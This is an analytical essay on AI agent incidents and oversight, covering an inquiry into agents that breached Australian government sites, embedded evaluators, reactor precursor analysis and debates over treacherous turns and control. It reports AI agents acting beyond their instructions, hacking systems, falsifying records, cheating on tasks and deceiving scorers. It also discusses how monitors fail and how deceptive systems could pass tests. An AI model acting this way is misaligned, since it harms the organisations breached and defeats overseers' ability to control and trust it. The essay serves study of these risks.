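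Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The committee also heard that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and that the agents had accessed data from at least five Australian government websites.

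Asked why nobody had called a minister, Kwon said that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had looked for technical contacts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, which quotes this answer, OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and tells affected organisations before it has all the facts. When an agent later hacked a New South Wales government system, OpenAI alerted the state within 48 hours, compared with 83 days previously. This is a substantial improvement, though it is only one case.

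Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Outsiders had no way to check this claim or OpenAI's account.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

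Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control". Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it redacted only confidential information.

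Anthropic has since largely kept its promise with one evaluator. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

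Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its assessment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

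OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations taking part have much narrower tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they may interview |
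| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI will share some valuable evidence, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research also negotiated a right to tell the public what it could not examine, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

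Assessors still have far less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Cruise failed in this way, since its staff knew the facts but the company did not pass them on.

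Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is correct, the dismissals give colleagues a reason to say less when evaluators interview them.

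Outside researchers can find problems even with limited access. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Old causes and new ones

The clearest recurring cause is the organisation at fault controlling the evidence. Robodebt's officials knew about the unpublished rulings, Cruise had the video, and OpenAI had the records of its agents. At Cruise and OpenAI, technical staff knew about the failure well before the outsiders who needed to know. AI companies can justify secrecy more easily because their records contain real trade secrets and sometimes information that would help an attacker, but an evaluator may need the same records to judge a risk.

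OpenAI's financial incentive is less direct than that of Australia's welfare department, which took in money whenever somebody paid a false debt. OpenAI gained nothing from Medicare statistics and says it now spends over $500,000 a day reviewing past incidents. Its incentive to neglect oversight would come from the cost and delay of doing it properly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that this happened. In a suit filed on 16 November, he blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint cites more than 80 losses of control, but OpenAI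 reported these incidents itself and no court has ruled on the claims.

The biggest change is in who can notice the harm. People who received a Robodebt letter knew that something was wrong, even if it was hard to prove. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer, did not know the agent existed and did not recognise any sign of the breach. For 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach either. An appeals process might have rescued many of MiDAS's victims, but it cannot help people who do not know they have been harmed. The developer therefore has to look for the harm first. OpenAI has billions of runs to read, so it relies on its own models to do much of the searching.

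Investigators' legal powers also differ, for reasons unrelated to the technology. Australia's royal commission could compel witnesses to testify and departments to hand over documents, whereas METR and Apollo see only what the companies agree to show them. A court can order disclosure, so if California's case goes ahead, it may reveal records that embedded evaluators could not have demanded.

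## How engineers judge whether a small failure warns of a large one

Even a complete record of an incident does not show how close it came to something much worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates this for reactors. Its analysts take a real event, identify the barriers that still protected the reactor core from damage, and calculate the probability that those barriers would have failed too.

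### How the NRC scores an event

In 1978 a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk urged the NRC to analyse precursors in this way. In March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC set up its precursor programme that summer, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

Companies that run reactors must report many kinds of fault and unplanned shutdown. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts score these reports. If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, they calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was only broken or unavailable, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The result determines what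 the NRC calls the event:

- a precursor, at 1 in 1,000,000 or more (the threshold is higher for shutdowns at some plants, to exclude routine ones);
- an important precursor, at 1 in 10,000 or more;
- a significant precursor, at 1 in 1,000 or more, which the NRC reports to Congress.

Most reports fall well below the lowest threshold. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 reports in 2024. Analysts set aside 141 after a first screening, and nine of the other 24 turned out to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection because the plant had not reported the fault.

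The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would have weighted all 74 equally.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio began inspecting the nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. On 6 March, one nozzle tipped over during a repair. The next day, after clearing away boric acid deposits, staff found a cavity about five inches long beside it, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Boric acid from the cooling water had eaten through the steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about 3/8 of an inch thick to hold the water in. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

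Staff found two more faults that autumn. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to pump the escaping water from a sump back to the core, but loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated how much the faults had raised the probability of core damage over one year.

| Fault | Added probability of core damage |
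|---|---|
| Corroded vessel alone | About 6 in 10,000 |
| Sump alone | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Pumps alone | 2 or 3 in 1,000,000 |
| All three together | About 6 in 1,000 |

The faults together were about ten times as dangerous as the sum of the separate figures. Most of the combined risk came from a single sequence, in which a large leak opens, debris blocks the sump and the operators cannot restore the flow:

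0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.005.

In a plant with a sound vessel, the yearly probability of a large leak is only about 5 in 1,000,000, so the same bad sump adds less than 1 in 1,000,000. A blocked sump matters only when there is a leak, and the corrosion had made a leak thousands of times more likely.

These numbers are much less certain than they look. Nobody had data on reactors with holes in their lids, so the NRC relied on experts' judgement of how the cavity might have grown. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. Estimates of the probability of a blocked sump also varied widely. A 1975 risk study put it at 1 in 1,000,000 with hardly any explanation, and later models used 5 in 100,000. For a large leak at Davis-Besse, the NRC used 1 in 5, partly because of the debris at that plant.

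The analysis appeared almost three years after the discovery, too late to serve as a warning. It was useful because it ranked the event and showed which combination of faults had made it dangerous.

There had been earlier signs of the leak. In 1999 staff had to clean the air coolers in the reactor building nine times, after several years when the coolers had needed no cleaning. They blamed the reddish-brown discolouration on corrosion in the coolers themselves. The plant's operator later said the warning signs "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised", Nuclear Engineering International reported. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy document, contrasts this with the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Failed seals and strikes by loose foam had preceded those accidents, and their relevance was obvious in hindsight,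 while dirty coolers were a much less obvious clue to a hole in the reactor.

### Barriers that fail together

The arithmetic is easier to follow in an invented case. Suppose an AI agent tries to send a customer's confidential file to an outsider. A filter on outgoing messages fails to stop such files with probability 0.1. A second AI system, which monitors the agent and blocks suspicious messages, fails with probability 0.05. Finally, a human reviewer who checks the remaining messages fails with probability 0.02. If the three fail independently, the file gets out with probability

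0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that the reviewer reads only the monitor's summary of each message. A file that the monitor overlooks will not be in the summary, so one cause defeats both barriers, with probability 0.05. The file now gets out with probability

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

The risk is 50 times as high, even though the filter and the monitor each work as well as before. Hiring a more careful reviewer would not help, because the reviewer never sees the file. AI companies already use models to read most of their agents' records, so this kind of dependence is plausible.

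An incident is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it is more likely when the mechanism is shared. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the reviewer relies on the summaries, then notices that the reviewer approved a long message within seconds. If reviewers who rely on summaries are twice as likely to do this as careful reviewers, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability rises to 33%. If careful reviewers do it just as often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

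A file that got past both the monitor and the reviewer would be far stronger evidence that the reviewer relies on summaries. The probability of this happening is 0.05 if the reviewer relies on them and 0.001 if not. That ratio of 50 would raise the probability that the reviewer relies on summaries from 20% to about 93%. The manager could test this by planting fake confidential files rather than waiting for a real leak.

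Even before any incident, the manager should worry mostly about the less likely possibility. Averaging over both, the probability of a leak is

0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900, and over 90% of it comes from the case in which the barriers fail together.

### Whether the method works for AI

A calculation like the NRC's needs a known sequence of events that leads to the accident, known barriers with some estimate of how often each fails, reports of nearly all the relevant events, and a count of how much the systems were used. AI systems meet these conditions unevenly.

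Reactor analysts focus mostly on one outcome, core damage, and have mapped many routes to it. Some AI accidents are just as easy to map. Engineers could estimate the probability of each step in an accident where a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus, a child steps out and the car does not brake in time. They could break down data theft by an AI agent similarly. But there is no agreed list of steps by which an AI system might permanently escape human control, so nobody can say how many barriers to such an escape remained after a given incident.

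The barriers are also harder to assess, because an AI agent, unlike a worn pump, can look for a way around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried other approaches when one failed. A barrier's failure rate therefore depends on the agent it is meant to stop, and a rate measured with last year's model may be far too low. Repaired barriers also need testing, as Waymo's failed fix for school buses showed.

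Failure reporting is incomplete even for reactors. The NRC notes that plants do not usually have to report the failure of one of several duplicate pumps or generators, so its analysts can miss two overlapping faults. The gaps are far larger for AI. OpenAI overlooked its agent's breach of the Medicare portal for weeks. The public investigation of the Hugging Face attack was unusually detailed, but it happened because OpenAI gave the investigators access.

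How much a system is used is the easiest of the four to supply. The NRC knows how many reactors are running, so it can calculate a rate of precursors. AI companies log their agents' runs, but outsiders seldom see the totals.

### Accidents that nobody listed

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so their parts affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads quickly from one part to the next. Operators cannot foresee some of these accidents, or even understand them as they unfold. If Perrow is right, an analyst's list of accident sequences will leave out some important ones even with better data, and multiplying probabilities along the listed ones will underestimate the risk.

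Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply this theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They propose rating a system before anything goes wrong, scoring from 1 to 5 how tightly the AI is coupled to other components and how complex its interactions are. They also rate how easily people could step in, using criteria close to the four requirements for human oversight. For the worst case, they suggest imagining that a malicious person has taken control of the AI.

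One example of an unlisted failure comes from industrial controllers in the 1970s and 1980s that adjusted their own settings. Such a controller could run smoothly for a long time and then suddenly start to oscillate. While it ran smoothly, its data varied too little to keep its settings accurate, so they drifted. The oscillation supplied better data, and the controller became stable again. Designers could not have predicted this from older controllers with fixed settings, and a long record of smooth operation was no reassurance because the settings could drift during that time.

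The Hugging Face attack was similar in some ways, since it grew out of an unplanned connection between agents that were meant to be isolated. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that researchers did not usually guard against an AI escaping its test environment, because they did not believe current systems could do it. A list of accident sequences from that year might well have left this one out, although Williams and Yampolskiy recommended precautions.

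In normal-accident theory, a coupling score of 4 does not translate into a probability of an accident, and Williams and Yampolskiy admit that such ratings are partly subjective. Even if an accident is inevitable, the theory does not predict when it will happen. Williams and Yampolskiy cite a reply by Shrivastava and colleagues that the wait may be far longer than the system's working life. Some organisations do run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident, through constant training, backup equipment and a culture of vigilance. But after years of success, staff may start to take short cuts, which leave them unprepared when something unusual happens.

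Precursor analysis also partly answers Perrow. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was close to the first of its kind, yet the NRC could model it once inspectors had seen it. Engineers can use the method to learn from a surprise, provided that the surprise is mild the first time. This works best in a mature industry. The NRC reported that its precursors from 2015 to 2024 had revealed no new ways for components to fail, whereas AI developers release new models every few months and keep discovering new kinds of failure. For now, AI incidents are therefore more useful for identifying accident sequences than for calculating their probabilities.

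### What incident databases can support

The best-known public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which editors compile mostly from news reports. It accepts any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 750 incidents, and the numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026.

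This growth does not measure how much more harm AI is doing. The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, some of them years old. At least 15 concern Kosovo, while the whole category for AI agents and cybersecurity has 11. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he searched Kosovo's local press for cases that foreign media had missed, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a sign of how often harm occurs.

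Trends over time have the same weakness. TIME reported that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but attributed part of the rise to more media coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor with about 17,600 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure measures the number of incidents per use of AI.

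The entries also differ enormously in how many people were affected. The Dutch childcare benefits affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and Paeth and colleagues discuss whether to record such a case as one event or as one per family. In another entry, a name-reading system reportedly skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona.

Incident records often lack causes. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, only 188 of the incidents had been classified by technical cause, and the people classifying them often had to mark a cause as likely rather than known. One entry from February 2026 describes an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta AI safety director although she had told it to stop. To score this as a precursor, an analyst would need to know what finally stopped the agent, whether the emails were backed up, and how many people were using similar agents.

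The database can still show that a type of failure is possible and that it has recurred in different products. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) also uses it to compare incidents that led to a response with similar ones that did not, to see what might explain the difference. This comparison does not require a failure rate, but incidents that reach the news may differ from those that do not.

### Duties to report incidents

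Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that it regards as a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. That duty depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

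California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Both laws mainly cover harm that has already happened. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. It also covers one important kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The breach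 of the Medicare portal injured nobody, so SB 53 would probably have required a report only if OpenAI had found such deception.

Outside researchers will also learn little from the Californian reports, because the law exempts them from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The NRC, by contrast, publishes its detailed analyses and names the plant. It also learns about many broken safety systems before anyone has needed them. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to report a week-long monitoring outage even if no agent had misbehaved during it.

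## Arguments for and against applying the lessons to general systems

Better incident reports would show researchers more of what has gone wrong. To forecast how more general systems will fail, researchers also have to decide what stays the same as AI becomes more capable. People who disagree about this are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether the old failures will recur and others whether the old safety methods will still work, and the answer to one doesn't settle the other.

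### Whether a general system inherits every narrow failure

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) take the strongest view that narrow systems' failures will recur in general ones. They list AI failures from 1959 to 2016 and conclude: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They describe artificial general intelligence, a system that could work in every field, as a superset of all narrow systems. They infer that it would have all the narrow systems' failures, others that arise when those failures combine, and new ones that might threaten humanity's existence.

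Almost anything that people use often enough is likely to fail at some point. A lift with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each trip has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million trips, but this is not a reason to avoid using it.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of AI failures doesn't give a useful failure rate. Ten of its 16 entries date from 2015 or 2016, which they read as an exponential trend, but people were also using far more AI by then. The list also counts as a failure the one game AlphaGo lost in a match it won 4–1.

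Calling a general system a "superset" assumes that a system that can do everything narrow systems do will also do it in the same way. A general model that reads X-rays might never have learned to rely on a scanner mark, because the mark was useless in most of its training data. It would still misdiagnose some patients, but knowing about the mark would not help anyone predict which ones.

A general system inherits a narrow system's failures if it uses the narrow system as a tool. An agent that has to play Go has good reason to let KataGo choose its moves, but it would then lose to the same cyclic attack that beats KataGo. A hospital agent that relies on a sepsis score will repeat the score's mistakes unless something else in the patient's record contradicts them. Whether a failure carries over depends on how engineers built the general system, which they can check by inspecting it.

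The prediction about combined failures has been more accurate. The attack on Hugging Face combined cheating on impossible tasks with unauthorised communication between agents, and it would probably have been much smaller without either one.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker are also pessimistic about safety methods. Software companies often have volunteers test an almost finished product and report faults, but this would be reckless with a superintelligent system. They argue that cybersecurity can tolerate some successful attacks, whereas a single failure of a superintelligent system could be beyond recovery, and every security system eventually fails. This is a serious argument about the stakes, but it again relies too much on the word "eventually", because a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 years is very different from one that fails within a year.

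### Findings that outlast a change in the technology

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a more careful case in 2022. He had already argued that AI systems gain new kinds of ability as they grow, which makes extending current trends a poor way to forecast them. He then argued that many findings still hold after such changes, provided that researchers consider which generalisation is right and what could make it fail.

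He cited findings from machine learning. Researchers discovered adversarial examples in 2013, and these still affected every neural network he knew of, even after developers changed their training methods. Training networks on attacks remained the main partial remedy. He also cited the finding that networks with more and better general training need fewer examples to learn a new task.

For his third example, Steinhardt predicted how networks behave when their training has not settled what they should do. On a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly as intended), he rated their behavior about 8 if the training data were reasonably diverse and the network was already good at the task. A model trained on American photographs might misread a French street sign, but it would err in one of a few understandable ways, such as ignoring the text or mistaking the sign for a similar American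 one.

This matters for safety because a model trained on human approval might learn to do what people want, or it might learn to fool them. Picking out one of N equally plausible ways to generalise takes

log₂ N bits of information,

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eight possibilities take three bits, while 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities would take a thousand. Steinhardt expected the number of natural possibilities to be small, so that a little well-chosen information would be enough to select the right one. The CoinRun experiment fits this, since moving the coin in only a few per cent of the training levels largely settled which goal the agent learned.

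The first two findings have held up well. Go programs and language models were still vulnerable to deliberate attacks even after being trained to resist them, though longer reasoning now also seems to help. On learning from few examples, Relins and Birks (2026) observe in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that applying a model to a new task now requires no more than writing a prompt.

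Results are mixed on Steinhardt's claim that there are few plausible generalisations and his hope that a model will usually choose the intended one. When Anthropic's researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to sabotage safety work. This behaviour was not random, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, so a weak signal had a large effect. But the model generalised badly by default, so the experiment supports Steinhardt's claim more than his hope.

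Overseers also need accurate information. Wen and colleagues' reviewers approved wrong answers that looked convincing, and each of those approvals was misleading feedback. Steinhardt recognised that judging a model's outputs might not be enough to rule out deception, and he hoped that interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, would supply the missing information.

Steinhardt turned to biology to show that findings can carry over across much larger differences. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of researchers chose to study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought phages too simple to reveal much about complex organisms. The group's work helped lay the foundation of molecular biology. Jacques Monod later worked out how bacteria switch genes on and off, and much of what he found also applied to animals. Steinhardt conceded that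 all living things share an ancestry and neural networks do not, but he pointed out that few people at the time had considered phages an obvious choice.

A commenter replied that these biologists already knew a great deal about humans and were looking for mechanisms that humans might share. The commenter compared AI researchers to aliens who study bacteria to predict people they have never met. The aliens might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two and navigate mainly by sensing chemicals.

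This objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because researchers have since found reward hacking like the boat-racing agent's in general-purpose systems. But the objection still applies to systems far more capable than today's, and Steinhardt's own account gives it some support. He wrote that the mechanism behind a lasting finding is often obvious only in hindsight, which makes it hard to know beforehand which findings will last.

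He also accepted that experiments would be useless against a deceptive AI much smarter than people, because it could change its internal workings to mislead the tools. He thought the aim should be to keep training from ever producing such a system.

### When a good record misleads

In a warning from his book *Superintelligence*, republished as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic and a military drone firing at civilians. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a general AI in isolation, finds that it behaves better the smarter it gets, and releases it, with disastrous results.

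Bostrom argues that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A weak system with bad goals reveals them through its mistakes. A system that understands its position may recognize that cooperating is the best way to be released, and cooperate until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to. He calls the shift away from cooperation a treacherous turn.

The improving record that followed the accidents is misleading evidence about general systems, though the accidents themselves are not. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe system has a 95% chance of passing the tests. If a dangerous system that cannot hide its danger has a 10% chance of passing, a pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to about 90%. If a dangerous system can hide its danger well enough to pass 95% of the time too,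 the probability stays at 50%, however demanding the tests looked.

Bostrom adds that an AI might even malfunction in some reassuring way so that its engineers would learn a false lesson and trust its successor too much.

A treacherous turn can also happen without deception. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, and it becomes more helpful as it improves. Then it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal has not changed, but it can now use a method its designers had not considered.

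The record of driverless cars so far supports the first half of his story. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had travelled more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on the same roads. This is good evidence about cars, but it may not apply to general systems, which, unlike cars, could have a reason to behave better when they are being tested.

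The evidence on the second half is less clear. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some falsified records, long before they could have got away with it, so capable systems do not always cooperate while they are weak. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. But developers can count only the misbehaviour they detect, so a system that concealed itself well would not appear in the record. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach, even though its agent was not known to be hiding.

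The version without deception has more support. A weak model can only give up on an impossible task, but a more capable one may find a way to cheat, as OpenAI's agents did.

None of this shows how soon a dangerous turn might come. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) notes that *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the abilities that could enable a loss of control, but not at the levels required. The safety report came out months before the July attack. In September, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards.

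Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that even genuine lessons from weaker systems may be of no use for the first AI that can overpower people. Until that AI exists, engineers can make mistakes and correct them. But their methods will not have been tested on an AI that powerful, and if the methods fail then, nobody gets to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

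Many space probes do work, because engineers can test them beforehand in the cold, vacuum and vibration they will face. The comparable condition for an AI is a real chance to seize power, which no developer would want to offer. A developer could instead make an AI believe it had such a chance. There is some evidence that this could work, since the July agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. But more capable models may be better at recognising a staged opportunity, so these tests could become less informative as they become more important.

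### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the agent reliability study, are far more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can keep control of advanced AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the term doesn't imply that AI will be unimportant.

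Their argument separates capability from power, meaning the ability to change things in the world. An AI causes a loss of control only if it is both capable and powerful, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is easier to limit its power than to guarantee its good intentions. They list methods that already work elsewhere:

- least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires;
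- circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, like those that stock exchanges adopted after the 2010 "flash crash";
- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state;
- reversible actions, which let people undo what a system has done.

Some advocates of audits and monitoring do not want a person to approve every decision. They expect the reviewer either to approve decisions without scrutiny or to slow the company down until a less careful competitor wins. Audits and monitoring would let people intervene only when something looked wrong.

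Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary business practice to filter out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. If one system in ten is dangerous, and each of five stages of testing and limited use independently exposes half of the remaining dangerous systems, about one in 290 of the systems that pass all five stages is dangerous. But if the dangerous systems misbehave only when the stakes are high, or behave well whenever they recognise a test, the stages expose none of them and the share remains one in ten.

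Narrow systems show that unreliable AI can enter safety-critical use without any deception. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model, although it missed most sepsis cases when the University of Michigan tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the model to explain why safety-critical fields are slow to adopt complex AI, but its faults did not keep it out of hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence from driverless cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and now leads the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit were less careful and failed. They believe safety was part of the reason. They add that pressure on companies to be safe works when people can trace the harm to a product, as they can after a crash, but works poorly when they cannot, as with social media. An agent's undetected break-in is more like the social media case, because the victim does not know whom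 to blame.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score over long periods would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. The events of July 2026 tested this prediction quite directly. The agents were ineffective, since they gained nothing in the evaluation, but this did little to protect Hugging Face.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still maintain that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they now say that controlling more capable agents will require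 new research.

They also see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis. Dangerous behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. This is a fair point about these agents, but any incidents that stayed hidden could not have been counted as evidence against it.

If known methods would have worked, the company was at fault for not using them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, by a scholar of technology law, goes further and argues that software will naturally try every option if nobody specifies its limits, a problem computer scientists have known about for decades. But OpenAI's instructions did specify a limit, and many agents noted that the attack went beyond their task. There was no barrier that would hold when an agent ignored its instructions.

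Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues for continuity on more general grounds. Its two authors, who say they have no expertise in AI, have spent their careers studying environmental risks. They say that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. That is a reason to try the old methods first, but hardly evidence that they will be enough.

The most important objection is that AI may improve too quickly for the lessons to apply. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. The journalist Derek Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. If AI improves gradually, each system tested will be similar to the next one.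 After a sudden jump, a company would be relying on tests of a system that no longer resembled the one it was running. The disagreement about safety engineering is therefore largely about the pace of progress, which studies of past accidents cannot settle.

Skorburg argues that agents are currently too unreliable to carry out a takeover. He contrasts AI companies with Waymo, which made its cars reliable in a small, sunny area before expanding. AI companies, he says, release agents that can attempt far more than they can do reliably.

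How much protection this gives depends on the task. Suppose 700 agents independently attempt a break-in, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

Now suppose the 700 agents need to stay hidden, and each has a 1% chance of a blunder that exposes them all. The chance that none of them blunders is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. Unreliability is therefore a good defence against a long conspiracy but little defence against an attack that has to succeed only once. Real agents share a model and tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are weaker than these calculations suggest.

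### Checking an answer without redoing the work

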